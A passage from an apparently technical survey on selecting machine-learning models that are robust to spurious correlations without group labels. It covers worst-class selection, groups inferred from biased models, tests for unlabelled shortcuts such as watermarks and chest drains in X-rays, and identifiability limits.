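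One explanation is that groups of equal size can differ in difficulty. Ye and colleagues trained a small network on coloured digits with minority groups of 344 and 325 images. ERM scored 82.8% on the first group and 3.7% on the second, which corresponds to class accuracies of about 99.1% and 94.7% at the training proportions. Their own method raised accuracy to 84.6% on the second group and to about 98.6% on its class. Selecting by worst-class accuracy would therefore have picked the better model, but the margin would have been only about four points, compared with a gain of 81 points on the second group. The counterexample is possible, but real networks often lack its symmetry.

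### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*NeuronTune* (2025) includes a direct test of worst-class selection. Tuned this way, JTT scored 84.2% on Waterbirds and AFR scored 89.0%, only 2.5 and 1.4 points below their published results with validation group labels. On CelebA, JTT fell from 81.1% to 52.3% and AFR from 82.0% to 68.7%. The results with group labels come from the original papers, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. But other results also suggest that selecting without group labels lowers scores on CelebA. Yang and colleagues report a similar score for JTT, 48.3%, and GERNE lost 12.1 points under worst-class selection.

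Methods that are less sensitive to selection look much better on CelebA. NeuronTune itself retrains the last layer after switching off features that are more active in misclassified examples than in correctly classified ones. It scored 83.0% on CelebA with worst-class selection and 83.1% with its own label-free score, which adds up the sizes of those activity differences. Ye and colleagues also selected by worst-class accuracy for their 84.4%. They tried average and worst-group accuracy too but did not publish a comparison, so it is unknown how much accuracy their method loses when selection uses only class labels.

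Other scores that don't use group labels still do badly. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), JTT selected by overall validation accuracy improved on ERM on only one of four datasets, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that used validation loss to choose the strength of a correction. Compared with simply continuing to train, this raised average accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 12.6 points (interval 3.7 to 21.6).

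### When to use worst-class accuracy

A developer who has no group labels and whose classes differ in size should select models by worst-class accuracy instead of average accuracy. Worst-class selection did better on all 12 SubpopBench datasets. When the classes are nearly equal in size, it is unlikely to do harm but may add little.

Worst-class accuracy is most dependable for rejecting models. Worst-group accuracy cannot be higher than worst-class accuracy on the same data, so a model with 60% accuracy on its worst class has a group at 60% or below. But a model with 95% on its worst class may still have a group at 20%.

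The rarest class also needs enough validation examples for its accuracy to be estimated reliably. In Ye and colleagues' version of CheXpert, the validation set has only 49 images without a finding, and they used half of the set for selection. That leaves about 25 such images, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of nearly nine percentage points.

A developer who suspects a particular spurious attribute can use a rough guess at $\pi$ to decide whether group labels are worth the effort. On Waterbirds, where $\pi$ is 50% in the validation set, BAM scored higher with ClassDiff (89.1%) than when tuned with group labels on a twentieth of the validation set (86.2%). Group labels were far more useful on CelebA, where $\pi$ is 6% in the blond class. JTT scored 82.2% there with group labels on a twentieth of the validation set, about 1,000 portraits, and 52.3% with worst-class selection.

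## Selecting a model with inferred groups

Selecting a model by class accuracy fails when a large class contains a small minority group. Without group labels, a developer can use an algorithm to infer which validation examples break the correlation, then select the model that performs best on these *inferred groups*. This requires no annotators, but the inferred groups can be wrong, as the SpRAy labels for Follicles were.

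### Splitting the validation set with a biased model

Most methods of this kind start with a *biased model*, trained so that it relies mainly on the shortcut. On Waterbirds, such a model labels birds largely by their background, so its predictions can stand in for the missing background labels. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Train the biased model with class labels only.
2. Run it on the validation set and sort the examples into cells by true class and biased prediction. Two classes give four cells.
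3. Score each candidate by its accuracy on the worst cell, or by its average accuracy over all cells.

The cells where the biased prediction is wrong should contain most of the exceptions to the correlation. Garg and colleagues calculate how many. If a share $\rho$ of the examples follows the correlation and the biased model's prediction departs from the spurious attribute with probability $\epsilon$, the share of exceptions among its mistakes is

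$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, this is 72% for $\epsilon = 0.02$ but only 32% for $\epsilon = 0.1$. A biased model therefore has to follow the shortcut quite closely, or most of its mistakes will be on ordinary difficult images.

Models C, D and E from the counterexample with balanced classes show what the cells can add. Suppose each class has 1,000 validation images, 50 of them exceptions. A biased model with $\epsilon = 0.02$ gets 68 images in each class wrong, 49 exceptions and 19 others. A less biased model, which has mostly learned to recognize the birds, might get only five exceptions and the same 19 others wrong. The table gives each candidate's accuracy on its worst cell, assuming that the candidate's errors within a group are unrelated to the biased model's.

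| Candidate | True worst-group accuracy | Worst cell, strongly biased model | Worst cell, less biased model | Worst cell, biased model always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90% | 91.4% | 94.0% | 94.75% |
| Model D | 55% | 66.7% | 88.3% | 94.90% |
| Model E | 20% | 42.1% | 82.5% | 95.05% |

The strongly biased model ranks the candidates correctly by a wide margin, which no score based on class labels could do here. The scores are useful only for ranking, because they are poor estimates of worst-group accuracy (42.1% for a model at 20%). With the less biased model, the order is the same but the gaps are smaller, and each cell has only 24 images. At 88% accuracy, the standard error is nearly seven points, so a developer could easily choose model D over model C. If the biased model is always right, the cells for its mistakes are empty and the score becomes worst-class accuracy, which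 favours model E.

### uLA

Tsirigotis and colleagues use this approach for both training and model selection in *unsupervised logit adjustment*, or uLA. They first train a network by self-supervised learning, which uses no class labels and teaches the network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. They then freeze the network and train a linear classifier, the biased model, to predict the class from the network's features. This classifier has too little capacity to memorize many exceptions, so it tends to use whatever feature separates the classes most easily. On CelebA, such a classifier was 94.0% accurate overall, but only 75.4% accurate when every group counted equally.

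The final model starts from the same pretrained network. During training, uLA adjusts its output for each class $y$ according to the biased prediction $b$:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(h(x)_y + \eta \log \hat p(y \mid b)\right).$$

Here $h(x)_y$ is the network's own score for class $y$, $\hat p(y \mid b)$ estimates how often images with biased prediction $b$ belong to class $y$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose 90% of the images that the biased model calls waterbirds are waterbirds. With $\eta = 1$, the adjustment raises the waterbird score by 2.2 relative to the landbird score on these images. The network doesn't have to learn what the background already predicts, but to get a landbird on water right, it has to score "landbird" more than 2.2 above "waterbird". At test time, uLA drops the adjustment and uses $h$ alone.

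For model selection, let $S_{y,b}$ be the validation examples with true class $y$ and biased prediction $b$. With $K$ classes, the criterion for a candidate $f$ is

$$\frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{y,b} \frac{1}{|S_{y,b}|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in S_{y,b}} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i) = y_i\right].$$

The criterion is the average accuracy over all cells. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Tsirigotis and colleagues instead use the lowest cell accuracy, which they found more suitable when there are few classes. They apply the criterion after every epoch and use it to choose among 128 random settings on Waterbirds and 64 on CelebA.

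uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. A related method that also adjusts the outputs with a biased network, but selects models using validation group labels, reached 90.5% and 88.1%. The CelebA result is far above the 52.3% that JTT scored there with worst-class selection, though uLA also trains its model differently. It varied a good deal between runs, however, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

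On Waterbirds, Tsirigotis and colleagues used a standard network pretrained on ImageNet instead of self-supervised training. The Waterbirds result therefore shows that a linear classifier on general-purpose features can be a useful biased model, but it doesn't test the self-supervised part of uLA.

### When the biased model learns too much

Tsirigotis and colleagues tested the criterion on a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each class usually has its own kind of image corruption, but 1% of the training images break this pattern. They ran two hyperparameter searches, one with the usual biased model, a linear classifier on self-supervised features, and one with a biased model trained end to end on the class labels. The criterion's correlation with group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82 in the first search and 0.69 in the second.

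The size of the advantage is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.72 to 0.89 and 0.59 to 0.77) and the result comes from one dataset. The explanation is still plausible. A network trained end to end can fit the whole training set, including the exceptions. If it also learns the real feature well enough to classify held-out exceptions correctly, its mistakes no longer identify them, and the criterion becomes ordinary accuracy, as in the last column of the example above. Memorizing the training exceptions is not enough to cause this, since the network could still misclassify new ones.

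The criterion has another weakness in uLA, where the search also varies how long the biased model is trained, from 50 to 5,000 steps on Waterbirds. Two candidates can therefore have different biased models and different cells, which makes their scores hard to compare. It would be safer to fix one biased model first and score every candidate on the same cells.

### Early stopping and image clusters

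Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang proposed an earlier version in 2021, in which the biased model is a network stopped early in training. Tsirigotis and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 78.5% on Waterbirds and 78.9% on CelebA. The ERM models that Bardenhagen and colleagues selected with true group labels reached 86.7% and 77.8%, respectively. If the training methods were comparable, using inferred groups lowered accuracy by about eight points on Waterbirds and did not lower it on CelebA. But somebody still has to decide when to stop training the biased model, and JTT has the same problem with its first model.

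Another option is to group images by how they look, as *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (Roburin, Corbière and colleagues, 2022) does. Its method, GramClust, briefly trains a network on the class labels and computes a Gram matrix for each image. This matrix records which of the network's features tend to be active together, wherever they occur in the image, so it captures textures and colours better than shapes. GramClust clusters the training images by these matrices and assigns each validation image to one of the clusters. Each combination of class and cluster is an inferred group. GramClust then trains a model with Group DRO on these groups and selects the model by its accuracy on the worst one.

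They report two versions of the method:

| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| With true group labels | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| With inferred groups | 85.3% | 80.3% |

Roburin and colleagues used the training settings that Sagawa and colleagues had found for ordinary Group DRO in the first version, but tuned the settings for GramClust in the second. The gain on CelebA may come from this tuning, so it does not show that inferred groups are better than true ones.

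### XRM and its count of imitated mistakes

A biased model needs settings of its own, and choosing them by worst-group accuracy would bring the group labels back. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, address this with a rule that needs only class labels. XRM trains two networks, each on a random half of the training data. For every example, the network that did not train on it makes a prediction. XRM then replaces the example's label with this prediction, with probability

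$$\left(p - \frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{K}{K-1},$$

where $p$ is the network's confidence in its prediction and $K$ is the number of classes. With two classes, a mistake made with 90% confidence replaces the true label 80% of the time, and a mistake at 55% confidence does so 10% of the time. The other network then learns from the wrong label, so both networks come to rely more and more on the shortcut.

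Pezeshki and colleagues try ten settings and keep the one with the most changed labels at the end of training. The count is a sensible measure of bias because a shortcut produces confident mistakes on held-out examples. On Waterbirds, they found that the count rose with the final model's worst-group accuracy. In a grid of learning rates and weight decays on that dataset, the setting with the most changed labels led to a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%, and many others did nearly as well.

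A network can also make confident mistakes because the labels are wrong or because it has learned badly. Pezeshki and colleagues discard the rare settings where every example of one class is misclassified, but settings with less extreme failures could still be selected. A developer who expects about 5% of examples to be exceptions therefore has reason to be suspicious of a setting that changes 30% of the labels.

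After training the two networks, XRM marks an example as an exception if either network misclassifies it. It does this for both the training and the validation examples, so any method that needs groups, such as Group DRO, can use the inferred groups for training and model selection.

### How much the selection step contributes

With XRM groups, Group DRO averaged 80.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. It averaged 80.5% with true groups and 67.7% with classes in place of groups. These results are impressive, but they don't measure model selection because the groups also changed the training. ERM gives a cleaner test, since it never uses groups in training and only the selection rule differs:

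| Dataset | ERM, worst class | ERM, XRM groups | ERM, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| CelebA | 54.3% | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| CivilComments | 67.2% | 64.7% | 74.0% |
| MetaShift | 64.2% | 71.7% | 69.8% |

On the first four datasets, selecting with true groups improves on worst-class selection by 2.9 points on average, and selecting with XRM groups improves on it by 0.8. The CivilComments result for XRM varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

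All three rules had few good candidates to choose from. Pezeshki and colleagues tried only ten settings, with a weight decay of at most 0.001, while the best ERM model that Idrissi and colleagues found on CelebA had a weight decay of 0.1. A selection rule can't find a robust model if the search didn't produce one, so XRM's strong results with Group DRO probably come more from training on the inferred groups than from selecting with them.

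Using inferred groups in training can also reduce worst-group accuracy. When Pezeshki and colleagues discarded CivilComments examples until all groups were the same size, worst-group accuracy was 71.1% with the true groups, 65.4% with classes as the groups and 44.6% with groups inferred by XRM.

### When the easy feature is the right one

All methods that rely on a biased model assume that the feature a network learns first is the spurious one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption for XRM on coloured digits whose shape agreed with the label in 75% of the training images and whose colour agreed in 85%. When shape was the real feature and the link with colour broke down in the test set, XRM with Group DRO raised accuracy from ERM's 37% to 71%. When colour was the real feature and the link with shape broke down, XRM lowered accuracy from 85% to 57%.

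The training data look the same in both versions, so a developer cannot determine which case applies from any score computed on them. Someone has to know whether colour is part of what the label means. Deciding this takes much less work than labelling groups, but it still requires human knowledge about the spurious attribute.

### Neural classification trees

Garg and colleagues (2026) build the inferred groups into the classifier. Their *neural classification tree* starts with one node per class. After a short round of training, each node splits into an "easy" branch for the training examples it classified correctly and a "hard" branch for the rest. The network then trains again to predict both the class and the branch. On Waterbirds, the hard landbird branch received 82% of the landbirds on water in the test set. On CelebA, the hard blond branch received 73% of the blond men.

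The method selects checkpoints and hyperparameters by *pseudo worst-group accuracy*, the lowest validation accuracy over the four branches of a two-class tree. Unlike uLA's criterion, it sorts the images by the candidate model's own predictions, so each candidate has its own split of the validation set. The score for the hard waterbird branch is therefore the share of images sent there that are waterbirds. If the tree mistakes a waterbird on land for an ordinary landbird, the mistake lowers the score of the easy landbird branch instead, and may barely change it if that branch has hundreds of correctly classified landbirds.

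Nevertheless, the score ranked checkpoints well on most datasets. Garg and colleagues measured its Spearman correlation with true worst-group accuracy, which is 1 when two scores put the checkpoints in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated:

| Dataset | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.92 |
| Coloured digits | 0.90 |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.71 |
| Digits with few 8s (UMNIST) | 0.43 |

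The correlation is lowest on UMNIST, where the classes are the digits 0–4 and 5–9 and the training set has very few 8s. Garg and colleagues explain that the 8s are fairly easy to classify, so many of them end up in the easy branch. ERM scores 93.9% on UMNIST's worst group, slightly more than the tree's 93.7%.

The correlations compare checkpoints across training epochs. Both scores may rise as training proceeds, which would produce a high correlation even if the pseudo score were bad at ranking finished models. Garg and colleagues also used the pseudo score to choose among 50 to 100 hyperparameter settings per dataset, but report no correlation across those settings. The final results are good, at 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA.

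### Finding exceptions after training has converged

Kumar finds the exceptions by blurring the training images and checking which predictions of a fully trained ERM model change. The idea is that the model classifies ordinary images by a rule that still works on blurred images, but has memorized the exceptions from fine details that blurring removes. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the images in each minority group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

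Kumar then splits each class into images whose prediction changed and images whose prediction didn't, and trains a new network on the four inferred groups in equal proportion. This step raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, five points below the same training with true groups. Errors in the inferred groups may explain the gap. Only 169 of the 462 flagged images are true exceptions, and about half of the flagged waterbirds are on water, so waterbirds on land make up roughly 13% of the images in the new training run instead of the 25% that true groups would give.

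Kumar tested the method on one dataset with one random seed and one amount of blur. The paper also gives no rule for selecting the final model. Blurring the validation images would probably not provide one, because the signal depends on memorization and the model was not trained on those images. The model's mistakes on the unblurred validation images are likely to be a better guide.

### Editing images to make a less biased validation set

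All these methods need some exceptions in the validation data. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) creates them by editing images. A vision-language model first lists keywords for every training image. For each class, *BiasEdit* picks the keyword most informative about it, such as "water" for waterbirds. An image-editing model then makes two new versions of each image, one with the keyword attribute changed and one with the class changed.

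Seo and colleagues use 20% of the training set for validation and argue that the edited data make this validation set more suitable for selecting a debiased model. If every original image follows the correlation and every edit succeeds, two thirds of the resulting images are exceptions to it. Average accuracy on that set would give the exceptions, as a group, twice as much weight as the images that follow the correlation.

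They trained on datasets with no natural exceptions at all and selected each model in two ways, by validation accuracy and by test accuracy on the exceptions. The second rule uses the test labels, so it shows the best that a checkpoint could have done. These are the accuracies on the exceptions:

| Dataset | BiasEdit, validation | BiasEdit, test | Ordinary training, validation | Ordinary training, test |
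|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.3% | 69.0% | 21.7% | 34.2% |
| Faces, young or old (BFFHQ) | 62.5% | 71.3% | 38.0% | 44.0% |
| Dogs and cats | 59.0% | 69.0% | 20.0% | 25.8% |

BiasEdit does much better than ordinary training under either rule. But the loss from selecting on validation data is 9 to 11 points for BiasEdit and 6 to 12 for ordinary training, so the edited validation set brings no clear benefit. Testing its effect properly would require training on the edited images, then selecting the checkpoint once with edited validation images and once without. Also, if the data was split after editing, an image could be in the training set and its edited copy in the validation set, and this leakage would make the validation scores too high.

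Seo and colleagues also point out that several earlier studies selected their final models by test accuracy on the exceptions. This inflates the results and can also lead to choosing a model that largely reverses the shortcut. On Waterbirds, for example, a model trained with a method called SelecMix and selected this way got 83.7% of the exceptions right but only 27.9% of the ordinary images.

### Label use that remains

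None of the methods below uses true groups to compute its selection score, but group labels may have influenced other choices. The accuracies are for the version that each paper presents as free of group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Choices to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| uLA | 86.1% | 86.5% | Search ranges that differ by dataset; a check of the image alterations with attribute labels |
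| GramClust | 85.3% | 80.3% | Network layer used for the clusters |
| XRM with Group DRO | 88.1% | 89.1% | Decision to freeze the image networks |
| Neural classification trees | 88.0% | 86.1% | Length of the first training round |
| Kumar's blur test | 80.8% | – | Amount of blur; choice of the final checkpoint |

The clearest case is GramClust, for which Roburin and colleagues compared network layers by how well the clusters matched the true backgrounds of the Waterbirds validation images. The last layer they tried matched best, at 93.4%, and they used it in their comparison of clustering features. A developer who doesn't know the spurious attribute could not compare layers this way.

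Tsirigotis and colleagues used attribute labels to confirm that self-supervised training had not erased the spurious attribute from the features, but did not use them to rank models. Their search ranges are harder to judge because they don't explain why they tried values of $\eta$ up to 3 on Waterbirds but only up to 1.5 on CelebA. The criterion selected the highest value on both datasets, so a wider search might have led to a different choice.

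Garg and colleagues run the first round of training for one to three epochs, depending on the dataset. They do not list this setting among the hyperparameters they searched, and it matters for the same reason as the length of JTT's first round. However, some of their other settings are not the ones with the best test results, which is some evidence that they did tune without group labels.

The Waterbirds results also benefit from that dataset's balanced validation set, except for Kumar's, which has no stated selection rule. CelebA is therefore the better comparison, and three of the four results there are above 86%. Inferred groups are thus a promising option for strong, easily learned shortcuts, although an unknown part of these results comes from the training methods.

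### Checking a proxy with a small labelled sample

A developer who can name a suspected spurious attribute can test whether inferred groups rank models correctly before relying on them.

1. **Fix the cells.** Train one biased model, split the validation set and keep the same split for every candidate.

2. **Pick about ten clearly different candidates.** They should include ERM and several strengths of regularization. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are too similar to be a useful test.

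3. **Label examples from every cell.** In the two-class example with the strongly biased model, the biased predictions are wrong on 136 images, and 98 of these are exceptions. Finding as many by random labelling would take about 1,960 images. But the developer also needs a random sample from the cells where the biased model is right, because it may have missed some exceptions. If 100 images from such a cell include none, the true share is probably below 3%, which could still mean 28 exceptions in a cell of 932.

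4. **Correct for the uneven sampling.** If a cell has $N$ images and the developer labels $n$ of them at random, each labelled image counts $N/n$ times when calculating accuracy on the true groups. Without this correction, the estimate would mostly reflect the images that the biased model gets wrong.

5. **Compare the two rankings.** Rank the $m$ candidates by the proxy and by worst-group accuracy on the labelled sample. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of candidate $i$ and there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is

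$$1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}.$$

With ten candidates, the correlation must be above about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance at the 5% level. Noise in the labelled accuracies tends to lower the correlation, so a moderate value doesn't prove that the proxy is bad.

6. **Measure what the proxy's choice would cost.** A high correlation can hide a bad choice at the top. If a proxy puts the fourth-best of ten candidates first and otherwise keeps the right order, the correlation is 0.93. Whether this matters depends on how far the fourth-best model is behind the best one. The developer should therefore also subtract the labelled worst-group accuracy of the proxy's choice from that of the best candidate. If the difference is larger than the sampling error, the labelled sample is the better basis for choosing among these candidates.

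## Checking for shortcuts that nobody has labelled

A labelled validation set can test only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Suppose every Waterbirds image has a correct group label for bird and background, but some images also have a photo agency's watermark, which no label records. In each of the four groups, the watermark agrees with the class for 95% of the images, meaning it is present on waterbirds and absent from landbirds. A developer has to choose between two classifiers:

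| Classifier | Each labelled group | Watermark agrees with the class | Watermark disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the watermark | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Uses only the bird | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Selecting by worst-group accuracy picks the classifier that relies on the watermark, and more labels of the same kind would not change that. Splitting each group by watermark would reveal the problem immediately, but somebody has to notice the watermark first. Only about seven of the 133 waterbirds on land in the validation set would have the wrong watermark.

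*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) builds a similar test from real photographs. The background agrees with the class in 95% of the training images, and a watermark agrees in 90%. An ERM network scored 98.9% on images like the training data, 91.9% when only the background disagreed with the class, and 66.5% when both the background and the watermark did. A developer with labels only for the background could not separate the last two cases and would see a combined accuracy of about 89% at the training proportions.

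Not every unlabelled shortcut does this much damage. Alavi analyses a simple case, logistic regression with unlimited data, where the core feature and the shortcuts are independent within each class. If the core feature agrees with the class with probability $p$ and shortcut $j$ with probability $\rho_j$, the classifier gets every group with an intact core feature right exactly when

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} > \sum_{j} \log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j},$$

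where the sum covers the shortcuts that training has not dealt with. A core feature at 99% contributes 4.6, and shortcuts at 95% and 90% contribute 2.9 and 2.2. Together the shortcuts outweigh the core feature, but neither does alone, so removing either one is enough. An unknown shortcut is therefore most dangerous when the real feature is weak or when several shortcuts point the same way. Neural networks follow this rule only roughly, because they also favour features that are easy to learn.

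### Two worlds with the same data

No selection rule can reliably find the right model from inputs and class labels alone. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows why, using coloured digits from two sources that were mixed without a record of each digit's origin. The table describes two worlds that could have produced the data.

| | Shape agrees with the label (source 1 / source 2) | Colour agrees with the label (source 1 / source 2) |
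|---|---|---|
| Shape defines the class | 75% / 75% | 80% / 90% |
| Colour defines the class | 80% / 70% | 85% / 85% |

In both worlds, shape and colour both agree with the label in 63.75% of the mixed images, only shape agrees in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Because the two datasets have identical distributions, a rule that uses only these data has no basis for choosing a different model in each world. Any model it selects will fail in at least one of them. A record of each image's source would identify the defining feature, because only that feature has the same relation to the label in both sources.

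The first theorem in *ZIN* generalizes this example. Let $X_v$ be the features that directly cause the label and $X_s$ the spurious ones, and suppose the input preserves both. The data come from several sources without a record of which, and the stated condition on the distribution is $P(X_s, Y) \neq 0$. Then there is another set of causal features, $X'_v$, that differs from $X_v$, includes at least one spurious feature, and could have produced exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels. The proof uses the fact that a joint distribution can be factored in any order:

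$$P(X_v)\,P(Y \mid X_v)\,P(X_s \mid Y, X_v) = P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s).$$

On the left, $X_v$ comes first and determines the label, apart from noise, while $X_s$ does so on the right. If there are several causal features, swapping one is enough.

The theorem shows that the second world is mathematically possible, but it may be implausible. Anyone can rule out a world where the background determines a bird's species. Group labels also rule it out, because calling the background a spurious attribute means that it does not define the class. But the labels rule this out only for the background, and the same argument applies again to the watermark.

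### Assumptions that break the tie

Methods without group labels need an assumption to tell the shortcut from the real feature, usually that a network learns the shortcut first. This is often true, and it explains much of the success of JTT and uLA. But the usual benchmarks make the assumption look more reliable than it is, because researchers use them for the very reason that ordinary training learns the shortcut on them.

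Lin and colleagues tested the assumption by training on digits from each world. The spurious feature agreed with the label in only 10% of the test images.

| Method | Record of sources | Shape defines the class | Colour defines the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

IRM (invariant risk minimization) looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every source. EIIL infers the sources from a biased ERM model and then looks for features that work across them. It matches IRM when shape defines the class, but it discards colour when colour defines the class. ERM and LfF rely on colour in both cases, so they do well only when colour defines the class. XRM failed in the same way in its own test with coloured digits.

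Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz want every method to come with a selection rule because each rule assumes something about how future data will relate to the training data. They compared nine algorithms on seven datasets under three rules. The table shows the results for ERM and IRM.

| Selection data | Assumption | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
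| Held-out examples from the training sources | Future data resemble the training data | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training source in turn | Future sources resemble past ones as a population | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Examples from the test source | The developer already has future data | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

On coloured digits, IRM beats ERM by 11.7 points when models are selected on test data, but trails it slightly when they are selected on ordinary validation data. Under any single selection rule, no algorithm's average over the seven datasets was more than one point above ERM's. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the assumptions untestable. A developer cannot test them with the data already available, but data from a new setting can still prove an assumption wrong.

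Records of when or where the data were collected can take over part of the work. The method that Lin and colleagues propose splits the data using an extra variable $Z$, such as time or location. It can identify the right features under two conditions, here in terms of $H$, the uncertainty that remains about the label:

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \;\text{ for every split } \rho,$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \;\text{ for some split } \rho.$$

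The first condition means that the causal features predict the label in the same way in every part of the data. The second means that, for every spurious feature $X_s^k$, at least one split exposes a change in that feature's relation to the label. Under some further assumptions, both conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Splits that can depend freely on the inputs and labels, as in EIIL, violate the first condition.

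Lin and colleagues also tested the method on CelebA, with smiling as the class and gender as a hidden spurious attribute. In the worst test setting, ERM and the new method with one extra attribute both had an accuracy of 47.6%. The new method reached 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM with gender labels. One of the seven is high cheekbones, which smiling may affect, although the theory excludes variables that depend on the label. On satellite data, the method predicted land cover in Africa after training on data from elsewhere. Its accuracy was 66.1% using location and 62.5% using climate, compared with 58.3% for ERM. They explain that climate directly helps to predict land cover, which violates the first condition.

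### Combinations missing from the data

Even labels for the right attribute cannot guide selection if the validation set has no examples that break the correlation. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this case with sMPI3D, a set of photographs of a robotic arm holding an object. The network has to recognize the object's shape, and the spurious attribute is its colour. There are six shapes and six colours. Each shape appears in only two to five colours during training, while the test set covers all 36 combinations equally.

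The 18,000 validation images lack the same combinations as the 180,000 training images. If blue cubes are missing, the validation set cannot measure accuracy on them, even if every image is labelled by colour. The table shows average accuracy over all 36 combinations.

| Colours per shape in training | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test images with a familiar combination | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
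| ERM | 31.9% | 47.7% | 71.9% | 83.1% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 31.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 82.2% |
| JTT | 31.9% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 83.3% |
| uLA | 59.6% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 98.1% |

ERM, Group DRO and JTT all score close to the share of familiar combinations, which is roughly what a network would score if it classified those correctly and the new ones wrongly. Group DRO is slightly below ERM in every column. JTT is about one point ahead of ERM with three colours and four points behind with four, but both gaps are within the spread between runs.

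uLA does much better, but Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute its advantage to self-supervised pretraining rather than to its inferred groups. The image alterations in that pretraining include random colour changes and conversion to greyscale. They are standard for this kind of training, but they also build in the assumption that colour matters little, which happens to be right for this task. The advantage might therefore be smaller for a shortcut that the usual alterations leave intact.

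*Project-Probe-Aggregate*, a fine-tuning method, is explicit about what it needs. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) specifies that every group is present in the training, validation and test data. That becomes harder to achieve as the number of attributes grows, since each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. In one of Alavi's experiments, 8,000 pictures of cats and dogs have four artificial shortcuts, each with a 95% correlation. The expected number of training images that break all four is

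$$8{,}000 \times 0.05^4 = 0.05,$$

so there will usually be none. Worst-group accuracy was 0.2% for JTT, 34.4% for Group DRO and 43.6% for DFR, although the animals alone support an accuracy of about 73%. A developer could know all four shortcuts, label them perfectly and still have no examples of the worst group.

### Chest drains in X-rays

The best-documented unlabelled shortcut comes from medicine. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions but not for the presence of chest drains.

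They found the shortcut by looking at mistakes. A radiologist reviewed the network's false positives and false negatives and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set as having a drain or not, which made it possible to measure the problem:

| Test cases | Area under the ROC curve | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
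| All pneumothorax cases | 0.87 | – |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that the network gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. The positive predictive value is the share of its positive results that are correct. The network does worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger and have the most to gain from a diagnosis.

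About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. Someone choosing a model using class labels alone could therefore easily pick the wrong one, because a one-point loss of accuracy on cases with a drain cancels a four-point gain on cases without one.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the problem automatically by clustering the network's features for the sick patients. Drains were present in 84% of the cases in a low-error cluster and 17% in a high-error one, a difference that would be clear to anyone who then looked at the images. The same procedure revealed little on a set of bone and joint X-rays. The network did badly on degenerative disease, but the two clusters contained similar shares of those cases, 12% and 8%.

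*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a more general weakness of clustering. Training tends to make a network ignore irrelevant variation, so differences in how the images were taken may leave little trace in its features. Manual review is also limited, because the reviewer has to recognize the pattern, and a rare but dangerous type of case may appear only once or twice among the errors.

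### Groups defined by the wrong attribute

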